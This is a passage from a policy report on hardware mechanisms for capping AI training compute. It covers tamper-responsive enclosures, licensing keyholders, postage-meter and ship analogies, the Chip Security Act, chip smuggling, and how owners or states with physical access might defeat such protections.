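Suppose that half the unexpected failures require a repair, as in the earlier example of sealed trays. A technician would then have to open a 72-accelerator rack about every 58 days. With an ordinary seal, each opening requires an inspector and a new seal. But opening a tamper-responsive enclosure erases the keys or disables the accelerators unless somebody disarms it first. Being able to disarm it would help a dishonest owner as much as a stolen licence key. If the encryption key is derived from the mesh, the technician also has to fit a new mesh and re-encrypt the software under the new mesh's key.

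The safest enclosure is one that nobody opens after it leaves the factory. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory to replace parts that wear out. A rack could likewise contain more accelerators than its owner needs. At the failure rate above, 23% of accelerators, or about 17 of the 72, would need a repair within three years. To have a given number still working then, an owner would have to buy 30% more at the start.

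That is more than owners are likely to accept. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a mechanism should add no more than 1% to 2% to the cost in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% if governments strongly support it. The 30% is probably somewhat too high, since many repairs involve parts other than the accelerators, and manufacturers could duplicate those parts more cheaply. But the figure assumes that the rest of the rack keeps working after each failure, and a leaking coolant pipe could disable the whole rack.

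Some clusters could work around dead accelerators better than others. In NVIDIA's 72-accelerator rack, central switches connect the accelerators, so the software can leave out a dead one. Google's TPUs pass data from neighbour to neighbour in a grid, so a single failure disrupts the routes between the others.

A sealed tray or board is a compromise, because a supervised workshop like the one described earlier could disarm the faulty unit and load new keys after the repair. Sealed boards would tie up far fewer working accelerators than sealed trays, because a tray of eight sent for repair would usually contain seven that still work.

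### False alarms

An enclosure that destroys its accelerator must almost never react by mistake. With one false trigger per 1,000 device-years, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 100 a year:

100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100

If false triggers destroyed 100 accelerators a year in a fleet of 100,000, replacing them at an assumed price of $40,000 each would cost $4 million, or 0.1% of the fleet's value. A 90-day training run on 32,000 accelerators would have about eight false triggers, in addition to almost 1,400 ordinary unexpected hardware failures. Owners could tolerate that, although they might find it harder to accept that a regulator's device had destroyed working hardware.

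A regulator could be 95% confident that an enclosure's false-alarm rate is below one per 1,000 device-years only after about 3,000 device-years of testing without a false alarm. That means running 10,000 enclosures for more than three months. Staat and colleagues' test of a running server lasted ten days, which is less than a thirtieth of a device-year per server.

Events that affect many devices together are harder to deal with than random faults, and the average fault rate would not reveal the risk of them in advance. If the cooling fails in a data centre and the heat sets off every enclosure's tamper response, the owner could lose the entire cluster in minutes. A faulty software update or a power cut that outlasts the batteries could have the same effect.

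Requiring two sensors to agree would nearly eliminate the random alarms. Suppose each device has two independent sensors and each gives a false alarm once a year. Across 100,000 devices, both sensors in the same device would give false alarms within a second of each other only about once in 160 years. But the enclosure would then not respond to an attack that only one sensor detected. Petrie and Aarne instead prefer sensors in different places that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot stop it by disabling a single part. O'Gara and colleagues similarly suggest that separate protections should check and trigger one another. Both ideas improve security but cause more false alarms.

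Designers could reduce the conflict by making the response more severe as the evidence of tampering gets stronger. A high temperature might only slow the accelerator and alert the regulator, while a broken mesh would erase the keys. Permanently damaging the device would require stronger evidence, such as both a broken mesh and a change in the radio signal.

### Reporting, erasing keys or disabling the chip

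The three main responses differ in what a dishonest owner loses and in what a false alarm costs an honest one.

| Response | Effect on a dishonest owner | Cost of a false alarm | Against an open adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Risk of inspection and no further licences | An inspection | Little use |
| Erase keys | Loses secrets and the ability to sign readings | New keys and a delay | Works only if the chip needs what was erased |
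| Disable permanently | Loses the accelerator | A new accelerator | Strongest, if the owner can't interrupt it |

Reporting intrusions is suitable when the owner fears discovery, and it could use regular all-is-well messages like those of the "Town Crier" seals. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify what an owner has done, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed.

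Erasing keys is the right response for a bank, because a module without its keys is worthless to a thief. An accelerator is valuable for its arithmetic, which needs no secrets, so an owner who opens the enclosure may lose the model in its memory and the key that signs its meter readings but could still have a chip that multiplies matrices. The licence check uses only the regulator's public key, so it contains nothing secret to erase, and erasing the chip's other keys would not restore a check that the owner had disabled.

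A designer can make erasure more effective by encrypting something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware. O'Gara and colleagues mention deleting the key that the chip needs to start, or the calibration values for its connections. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker. Every chip of a given type has the same firmware, so one leaked copy, perhaps from an employee of the chipmaker, could make all the wiped chips usable again. Calibration values that differ between chips would avoid that problem, but an owner who obtained the manufacturer's tuning procedure might be able to recreate them.

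Permanent disablement makes the accelerator unusable regardless of what the owner knows. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the overview of the flexHEG design, describes this as an option, with the enclosure blowing many microscopic fuses on the chip. Designers would have to build the fuses into the chip, so owners couldn't add them to existing accelerators. Some proposals instead involve physically destroying part of the chip.

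Permanently disabling an accelerator makes an attack more expensive than erasing only its keys, because an owner who risks only the keys can practise on the same accelerator repeatedly. If every failed attempt ruins the accelerator and half the attempts fail, freeing 32,000 accelerators means destroying another 32,000. At $40,000 each, the loss would be about $1.3 billion, more than the budget of the secret project that Petrie's embedded off-switches are mainly meant to stop. If practice raised the owner's success rate to 95%, however, the loss would fall to about $67 million.

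The enclosure must also be able to disable the accelerator when it is unplugged, or an owner would attack it then. It therefore needs stored energy to run its sensors and disable the chip from the day it leaves the factory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the chips powered even during shipment, much as hauliers keep some goods refrigerated. An enclosure that generates its own key needs no battery to protect secrets, but it still needs power to blow fuses.

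A destructive response also creates a new target, because a rival who could trigger it remotely could destroy a company's or a country's AI hardware. The design in the flexHEG overview keeps the tamper response separate from the rest of the system so that nobody can trigger it from a distance. Someone inside the building could still trigger it by attacking the enclosures, and the owner would lose the hardware even though the mechanism had worked correctly.

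### Prototypes for AI servers

As far as public documents show, nobody had published tests of a tamper-responsive enclosure on a working AI server by early December 2026. The start-up TamperSec is developing one. In a recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes a product that uses sensor layers and conductive traces to prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. The notice contains no test results.

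Researchers largely agree that tamper-evident enclosures will come before tamper-proof ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls tamper-proof containers much more technically challenging than tamper-evident ones. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but notes that they must be paired with enforcement. It lists designing tamper-proof enclosures among the main difficulties for flexHEGs.

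Petrie and Aarne outline a project to adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators within one to three years. They estimate two to ten person-years of work, including a study of how technicians maintain AI servers and, ideally, tests by outside attackers. An enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state might need a separate project. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether it is feasible.

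## Who owns the device, holds the keys and may lift the limit

An enclosure keeps the holder of a chip away from the meter, but people still have to decide who may open it for repairs, who signs the licences and when a user may exceed the limit. In the United States, for example, only approved companies may own postage meters. On a merchant ship, the master can lift the engine limit in an emergency without anyone else's approval, as long as the crew records and reports it.

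### Postage meters that customers may not own

A postage meter prints proof of payment on an envelope. Someone who defeated the counter could print postage without paying, so the US Postal Service requires customers to lease the machines from authorised providers, such as Pitney Bowes and Quadient, rather than own them. Part 501 of Title 39 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the provider to keep ownership of its meters permanently, except for those that the Postal Service buys or that go abroad.

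The provider must be able to account for each postage meter from the factory until its destruction. Technicians may access the inside of a meter or its security settings only at an approved site under the provider's supervision. A provider that discovers a possible security weakness must send the Postal Service a preliminary report within 21 days. The customer must keep the meter in their custody, show it to an inspector on request, report its loss or theft and eventually return it. If the customer breaks the rules, the Postal Service can withdraw permission to use a meter.

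Meters traditionally have two counters. The ascending register shows all the postage the meter has ever printed, and the descending register shows how much credit remains. Their sum should always equal the total credit loaded:

A + D = L

If a customer has loaded $500 and printed $180 in postage, the registers should show $180 and $320. A total other than $500 points to a fault or tampering. A chip could similarly record the operations it has performed and its remaining allowance, which should add up to everything its licences have granted. Rolling back only one counter would produce a detectable mismatch.

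Customers carried the old mechanical meters to a post office, where a clerk added credit and sealed them. Some users altered the counters and printed postage they hadn't bought. The Postal Service responded by phasing out mechanical meters. It stopped new leases in June 1996 and required the last meters to be withdrawn by March 1999.

Their successors print a barcode containing the date, the amount, the meter's identity, the readings of both registers and a digital signature. A secure device inside the meter holds the signing key. The Postal Service can verify the signature on any envelope it scans, so someone who builds a convincing printer still can't produce valid postage without a key. Anyone can photocopy a barcode, but the copy has the same register readings as the original, so the Postal Service can detect the duplicate if it scans both.

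The arrangement works largely because a letter is worth nothing to its sender until the Postal Service delivers it. The Postal Service, which loses money through fraud, therefore handles every item and can check it. No regulator handles a trained AI model in this way, because the developer can use the model as soon as the training run ends.

### Leasing accelerators and licensing repairs

| Postage rule | Counterpart for accelerators | Where the comparison weakens |
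|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps title | A chipmaker or approved cloud company owns the chips | The largest owners train models themselves |
| Only approved sites may open a meter | Licensed workshops repair sealed trays and boards | Hardware fails every day in a large cluster |
| The provider accounts for every meter | A register follows every chip until its destruction | Smugglers don't report missing chips |
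| The Postal Service checks the barcodes | None | The finished model never passes through the regulator's hands |

Under a lease, a chipmaker could require inspections, licensed repair and the return of old chips. It could also take back the hardware from a customer who broke the rules, without a new law. But a lease depends on courts to enforce it, and a government that had expelled the inspectors would be very unlikely to return its chips when the contract ended.

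Cloud access goes further, because the customer never touches the chip. In a small precedent from 1999, the Postal Service approved two systems for printing postage from an ordinary computer. E-Stamp gave each customer a secure device to plug in, while Stamps.com kept the secure hardware on its own premises. E-Stamp left the business within about two years, probably for commercial reasons, but the Stamps.com design also meant the Postal Service didn't have to worry about tens of thousands of devices in customers' homes.

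Cloud access would reduce the number of parties with physical access to AI chips to perhaps a few dozen cloud companies. The regulator would then have to make sure those companies knew their customers. US lawmakers already worry that Chinese firms rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NVIDIA applies new American rules on remote access worldwide. Cloud access also does nothing to limit a company that, like Google, trains its own models on accelerators it designs and keeps in its own buildings.

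The postage rules would be hardest to copy for repairs. A faulty postage meter can go back to the provider while the customer uses a replacement, but the 32,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier examples would need about 2,800 repairs a year. Technicians might also take bribes, as some tachograph fitters did from the truck operators who paid for their work. The postage system reduces that temptation because the provider owns the meter and controls the repair. An AI regulator could require the lessor to employ the technicians and pay for any losses they cause. But a chipmaker acting as lessor may have only a few very large customers and might be slow to accuse one of them.

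### A sealed engine limit that the crew can break

Since 2023 existing merchant ships have had to meet an efficiency standard set by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Many comply by limiting their engine power. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a ship that gives up 30% of its power loses only about 11% of its top speed:

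0.7^(1/3) ≈ 0.89

In a storm, however, that power might keep the ship off the rocks. IMO resolution MEPC.335(76), adopted in 2021 and amended in 2023 and 2024, therefore calls the power above the limit a "power reserve" and sets out how a crew may use it. On a mechanically controlled engine, a sealed stop screw can hold back the fuel supply, while electronic systems typically use a password. The crew may lift the limit only for the safety of the ship or to save life at sea. The resolution's examples include bad weather, ice, search and rescue, and escape from pirates. The procedure is as follows:

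1. The master or the officer in charge of the watch deliberately unlocks the reserve.
2. The crew records the time, the ship's position, the reason and the conditions, such as wind and wave height. The master signs the record, and the ship keeps it on board with supporting evidence.
3. The ship promptly notifies the country where it is registered, or the organisation that certifies the ship for that country, as well as the authorities at its next port.
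4. The crew restores the limit as soon as the danger has passed.
5. The country or its certifying organisation confirms this at the earliest opportunity, for instance from a photograph of the new seal and the engine's power log.

If the crew unlocks the reserve but doesn't use it, they still note this in the ship's logbooks.

A ship's master can override the limit without approval from shore, because a master in a storm can't wait for an answer. Afterwards, a master who blames a storm has to give a time and position, which anyone can check against the weather. The destination port can also inspect the ship, whether or not its home country is strict.

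### Emergency use of a capped cluster

An operator of AI chips might need an override if the licensing office lost its connection or a hospital depended on a model running on the capped chips. The chip could let the operator exceed the allowance while counting the extra operations, and report the count when it next connected to the office. It could subtract those operations from the next licence, so the operator would use future allowance early without increasing the total.

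A ship benefits from extra engine power only during the emergency, but a chip owner can keep a model trained with extra computation. An override of a FLOP cap would therefore need to allow only a fixed amount of extra computation. An owner who could freely repeat a one-day override on the 32,000-chip cluster would reach 10^25 operations in just over nine days. The chip could also slow its links to other chips during the override, which would hinder training but still let it run finished models. Recent training methods that need less communication would weaken this restriction.

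The reasons would be harder to verify too. A company could claim that it needed the chips to respond to a cyberattack, and it might be the only party that had observed the attack. If a regulator accepted such claims without evidence, owners would learn to invent emergencies to get the limit lifted.

### How many keyholders must agree

Somebody must also be able to change the rules, such as the size of the cap or the list of people who may sign licences. If one official held the only key, anyone who bribed, robbed or threatened that official could lift every limit. Petrie proposed requiring several signatures for this reason. In a k-of-n scheme, n people or organisations hold keys, and the chip accepts a change only if at least k of them sign it.

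The simplest version stores all n public keys in the chip, which counts the valid signatures from different keyholders. Another approach, secret sharing, splits a single key. For example, the secret number 7 can be encoded in the line y = 7 + 3x. Three people each receive one point on the line, at x = 1, 2 and 3, where y is 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret at x = 0, but one person alone cannot, because countless lines pass through a single point. Practical schemes use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing. The drawback is that whoever combines the shares then holds the whole key. Separate signatures avoid this, as do newer methods in which the holders sign jointly without assembling the key.

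Suppose five organisations hold keys. In a given year, each has a 5% chance that someone steals or misuses its key. Whenever a legitimate change is needed, each has a 10% chance of being out of reach or refusing to sign. If these events are independent, the chance that thieves obtain enough keys is

P(at least k stolen) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(5−i), for i from k to 5

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders out of five. A similar sum gives the chance that too few are willing and able to sign.

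| Signatures needed | Chance per year that thieves can change the rules | Chance that a legitimate change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

If a rule change needs only one of the five organisations to sign, the system is only as secure as the weakest of them. If all five must sign, any one can veto a change, and a lost key could freeze the rules permanently. Requiring three of five looks like a sensible compromise if the organisations are independent, but that is a generous assumption. Two agencies of the same government aren't independent, and five organisations that use the same signing software could lose all their keys at once. At Eskom, staff inside the issuing system allegedly worked with outsiders, and such collusion could spread from one keyholder to the next.

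Who holds the keys matters as much as how many are needed. Suppose the United States and an ally hold two of five keys, China and a partner hold two, and a neutral body holds the fifth. If a rule change requires three signatures, either side can make one over the other's objection with the neutral body's support. If it requires four, at least one must come from each side, so either side can block any change, including the repair of a security fault.

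If keyholders refuse to sign a new rule, the old one stays in force, but if they refuse to sign a weekly licence, the chips that need it stop. Under a four-of-five requirement, any two keyholders could shut down every capped chip in the world within a week by refusing to sign, if owners held no licences in reserve. A safer arrangement would let four keyholders approve a budget for the year and any two issue weekly licences within it. Two keyholders could then no longer stop the chips by refusing to sign weekly licences. A thief with two keys could use up the rest of the year's budget but could not exceed it.

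### Backdoors, kill switches and the Clipper chip

Sharing the keys doesn't satisfy people who object to anyone else having a key to their hardware. The best-known precedent is the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The government split each chip's decryption key between two agencies, NIST and a branch of the Treasury, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. This was a two-of-two scheme, but both keyholders belonged to the same government, so the split did little to reassure foreign buyers or Americans who distrusted Washington.

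The encryption method was secret, so outsiders could not examine it properly. But in 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories used a test device to show that a user could keep the encryption and make the government's access useless without opening the chip. Few customers wanted Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the plan within a few years.

Supporters of chip governance answer that Clipper gave the government access to what people said, while a FLOP cap needs only a count. A licence request can consist of a device identifier and the amount of past use. The flexHEG designers also want the guarantee processor to have a published design that outsiders can audit, which Clipper lacked. But a competitor who saw the count could tell when a company began a large training run and how long it lasted, which is a reason to send regulators totals at long intervals and to limit who sees them.

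Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Inspectors would have to take chips apart and compare them with the drawings under a microscope. If 1% of 100,000 chips had a hidden change, inspectors would need to examine about 299 to have a good chance of finding one, as with seals. Destroying that many accelerators at $40,000 each would cost about $12 million. If the guarantee processor were a separate chip, destroying samples of it would cost much less.

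NVIDIA rejects the idea on principle. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He cited the Clipper chip and argued that a built-in control is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. He accepted optional software that customers control, but NVIDIA has since made its Fleet Intelligence location tool mandatory for some foreign cloud companies. Stanciuc notes that the wider overhaul also includes continued checks at customers' sites and a compliance chief who reports to the board.

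Reber's warning applies in full to chip licences, because a chip that stops working without a signature has a kill switch. Proponents would make the switch hard to misuse by requiring several keyholders to sign each change and ensuring that nobody could trigger the tamper response remotely. Owners could also have the right to refuse a firmware update, which would stop someone who stole the manufacturer's key from disabling a whole country's chips overnight. But the same right would let a dishonest owner keep old firmware with a known fault, so designers have to decide which danger is greater.

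In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. NVIDIA denied that the chip had a backdoor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that badly designed controls could erode the trust that American dominance in chips depends on.

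Under a treaty, the remedy would be to give China a share of the keys and the right to take chips apart, or to use monitoring equipment that neither side has to trust, as Cankaya and colleagues propose. Neither option is available under an export control, which one government imposes on another. Chinese buyers who dislike the terms can also turn to domestic chips, which the cap would not cover unless China agreed to build it into them.

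### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have argued over many of these points since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, with a companion bill in the House by Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others. The act concerns where chips are and would not count or limit their operations. But it would help create a reliable record of where exported chips have gone, which a FLOP cap also needs.

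According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism would have to be able to reveal whether someone has illegally diverted the chips, and could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give a dishonest buyer time to remove incriminating items before the inspectors arrive.

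Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* presents the freedom to choose a method as an advantage. It describes a basic reporting duty, under which companies would tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere other than its licensed location. CSIS found that a draft of the bill postponed more invasive measures, such as throttling, until after a feasibility study. The draft also left open what would happen if users faked the location signals. The bill's sponsors have thus avoided, for now, the kill switch, the part a FLOP cap would most depend on.

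The case for the act rests on smuggling, but nobody knows its precise scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If they were all comparable to the chips in the earlier examples, they would fill 14 clusters of 32,000. Indictments and press investigations have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, but these give only a minimum. The rest of the estimate comes from statistical models and depends heavily on what share of smuggling has been detected.

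NVIDIA called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, compared with the computing power China already had. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that the company had complied with export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of putting national security at risk to boost profits, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Whether or not the charge is fair, it shows the conflict of interest any chipmaker would face if it both sold the chips and enforced the limits on them.

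The Commerce Department's export control bureau has so few resources that it finds smuggling almost impossible to stop, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The bureau can still punish companies within its reach. Fortune (2026) reports that the bureau fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping chipmaking equipment worth half that amount to China. But a front company, such as the fake property company that prosecutors alleged smugglers had used in a Florida case, has little to lose if it is caught.

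Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most thorough comparison of tracking methods in 2026. Its researchers considered five categories:

- physical inspections
- inspections by post
- inspections by video
- inventory software
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, clues from the network, and timed signals called pings

A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

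Trusted servers ping the chip and use the reply time to calculate its maximum possible distance, as in the fingerprint test described earlier. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless another device holds the chip's secret key and answers in its place.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would catch. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But the researchers see serious limits to pings and recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in an interview that tracking would mainly produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

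Industry has disputed that the technology is ready. Soon after the bill appeared, Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that location tracking was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that prototypes already run on H100s. It also complains that trade associations create a catch-22 by wanting proof at global scale before anyone may deploy the technology. Two sources told Reuters that Google was already tracking its own AI chips for security in 2025.

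Foster says NVIDIA was less doubtful in private. In an interview published on 12 November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", but put nothing in writing. NVIDIA did not answer the magazine's request to confirm his account, so the only source is one lawmaker who sponsors the bill. His account is consistent with the tool that NVIDIA made mandatory less than three weeks after the interview appeared.

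In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of NVIDIA's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access, while the other, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy condemned the plan and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from congressional leaders. The measures were not yet law in early December, but they have a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

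Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Somebody would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. The bill would revive the operating licence CNAS proposed in 2024 and again raise the question of who signs it.

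## How the protections fare against an owner with physical access

The chip that checks a licence sits in its owner's building, no matter how many governments sign the licence. Nobody has publicly tested a complete FLOP cap against skilled attackers with that physical access. Published assessments are judgements based on designs and on experience with older devices, and they differ on how much a state could achieve.

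### What cheating is worth

Most of the people who cheat older devices have little to gain and little to spend.

| Owner | Possible gain | Means | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household with a prepaid meter | Less than $100 from an illegal 600-kilowatt-hour token | Very small | Disconnection, a penalty or criminal charges |
| Haulier | More hours of driving per truck | Cheap devices, sometimes a bribe to a fitter | Typically a £200 fine in Britain in 1998 |
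| AI company | About $140 million of computation in the 90-day example, plus the model | Specialists and spare chips, but few people who can share the secret | Fines, prosecution or loss of the right to operate |
| State inside a treaty | An economic or military lead | Hundreds of specialists | Sanctions, or the end of its rivals' restraint |
| State that has left the treaty | The same lead | Thousands of specialists | Little that it has not already accepted |

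The computation in that one training run is worth about as much as 1.4 million illegal tokens. Older systems can also survive a lot of cheating, whereas a limit on AI training could fail because of a single owner. Eskom stays in business while losing billions of rand a year to theft, and limits on driving hours still prevent crashes even if some hauliers ignore them.

Petrie and Aarne argue that a protection need not stop every attack, as long as getting around it costs more than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances. Roughly, an owner has no reason to cheat if

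C + p × L > G

where C is the cost of defeating the protection, p the chance of being caught, L the loss that follows and G the gain. Enclosures and off-switches raise C, seals and inspections raise p, and laws or treaties raise L. Suppose a company would gain $140 million, would spend $32 million on freeing its chips and has a 50% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $216 million to deter it. If the company also gained a model worth $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $2.2 billion. A government that fears losing a war may not weigh costs in this way at all.

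### One chip at a time or all at once

An attack takes much less effort overall if the owner doesn't have to repeat it on every chip. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised emissions tests and copied it into about 11 million diesel vehicles. NiceHash likewise needed only new software to restore the mining speed of most of the graphics cards that NVIDIA had limited. A stolen signing key or a fault common to every chip could defeat a FLOP cap just as widely.

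If the owner has to work on each chip separately, the total cost is

C = F + n × c

where F is the cost of developing the method, n the number of chips and c the cost of applying it to one of them. For the 32,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples, a cost of $100 per chip adds only $3.2 million to F. At $10,000 per chip it adds $320 million, more than twice the rental price of the computation. Time matters too. If a hundred laboratories each freed one chip a day, they would need 320 days for the whole cluster. Petrie and Aarne expect the feasibility of such an operation to depend on its success rate, the available equipment, and the time and cost per chip.

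The number of seals would not stop an owner who can defeat each one quickly. At Johnston's median time of 43 seconds per seal, a practised person could defeat the seals on the cluster's 4,000 trays in about 48 hours of work, not counting anything done inside the trays.

A FLOP cap has one advantage over protections for secrets, which is that an owner has to defeat it on thousands of chips and leave them working. A thief may need to open only one accelerator to steal a valuable model.

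Designers can also limit how many chips one successful attack unlocks. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie suggests using different signing keys for different batches of chips. If a regulator divided 100,000 chips into 20 equal batches, a thief with one key could license 5,000 chips and would need seven keys for a cluster of 32,000. This helps only if the regulator stores the keys separately, because a thief who can reach one key can probably reach any others kept in the same office.

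### Companies under domestic rules

In the minimally adversarial setting, Ansari expects commercial actors to look mostly for weaknesses in software and licensing rules. Signed firmware and secure start-up, which high-end chips already have in some form, can in principle address these weaknesses.

Petrie and Aarne are more cautious and treat companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries. They expect the risk of whistleblowers to keep any secret effort small. If inspectors made random checks, a company would also have to confine detectable tampering to chips that it could plausibly report as lost. That might work for a few dozen chips, but not for 32,000. However, the risk of whistleblowers doesn't always prevent large frauds. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the emissions fraud, which came to light after outside researchers measured exhaust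 gases on the road. A regulator would want similar independent evidence, such as a data centre's power consumption.

Some proposals for domestic rules rely on confidential computing, hardware features that prevent even the server's operator from reading data while a processor works on it. A processor with these features can also sign a statement about the software it is running, and a regulator could ask for that statement before renewing a licence. In 2025 researchers showed that physical access can defeat these protections on current servers, in one case with equipment costing less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

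The manufacturers had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, however, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list protection against "basic physical attacks" among NVIDIA's goals but exclude sophisticated ones.

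The companies did respond in part. Intel updated the lists of certificates that verifiers should reject. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for another problem that required physical access to exploit, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that problem too as outside the threat model.

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought confidential computing might be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack it. But the researchers' attack used equipment that cost less than 50 euros, so it did not require a major effort. They attacked servers without the tamper-responsive enclosures discussed earlier, so their results do not show how well such an enclosure would work. The results do suggest that even a domestic regulator should combine confidential computing with seals and inspections.

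Confidential computing could also interfere with a meter. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's GPUs disable their performance counters in full confidential mode because the readings could reveal what a customer is doing. A meter based on those counters would need its own protected access to them.

Confidential computing's coverage is improving faster than its physical security. Ansari considered it better suited to tasks on a single GPU than to frontier training. By August 2025, however, NVIDIA supported up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one protected environment, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises protection across a whole Vera Rubin rack.

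### A secret programme under a treaty

A state that cheats covertly can employ far more people than a company can. Petrie and Aarne suggest it might use hundreds of specialists, since secrecy and technical espionage are part of ordinary state security work. But the state's declared chips must still pass inspection.

Ansari argues that physical protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and should leave detectable evidence if a state attacks its own chips. Ansari accepts that a state's laboratories could alter individual chips but considers altering thousands "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". Inspectors would look for damage, take a few chips apart and compare their findings with a register.

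Petrie and Aarne also accept tamper-evidence for verification. They concede that some older seals can be defeated but think that doing so across much of a data centre would probably attract attention. This is less reassuring given that Johnston's team got past all 244 seal designs it studied. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from cameras, surprise visits and well-trained inspectors.

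Petrie and Aarne would add intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. They point to the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement whose impromptu inspections made secret violations harder. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no inspectorate of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme while a party to it.

A state may also help design or manufacture the protections. Petrie and Aarne warn that the state could introduce subtle weaknesses that other parties would find very hard to rule out, and Ansari worries about changes made before the chips leave the factory. Publishing the design and examining random samples would help, but neither could prove that every device was sound.

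Another approach relies less on the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a plan where equipment on the network cables collects evidence of what a data centre has computed. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the equipment was wired correctly. Seals and hardware keys would never be the only defence against tampering. This plan works well against a state that cheats covertly, because the guards can stay for as long as the state remains in the treaty.

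### A state that cheats openly

Once a state stops hiding its tampering, inspectors no longer deter it. In the formula above, L falls to almost nothing, so the cap works only if C exceeds G. A treaty that relied on seals would therefore limit its members only while they chose to stay in it, which is the main argument against settling for tamper-evidence. Petrie and Aarne write that a promise about future chip use is credible only if the owner cannot later physically disable the mechanism.

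The existing technology falls short of that standard. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise the best current secure enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate the cost of compromising each additional device. They imagine a state assigning thousands of experts to find a method that works, then applying it systematically.

The main disagreement is therefore over Ansari's view that such work would be uneconomic on thousands of chips, and neither side has a measured cost to support its case. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, the 32,000 accelerators cost about $1.3 billion. If freeing each one cost another $40,000, the state would pay twice as much for its cluster, and a government seeking a military lead might well accept that. To make the work uneconomic for such a government, the protection would probably have to cost several times the price of the chip to defeat,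 or destroy many of the chips in the attempt. Losing chips would be especially serious for a state that could no longer buy replacements.

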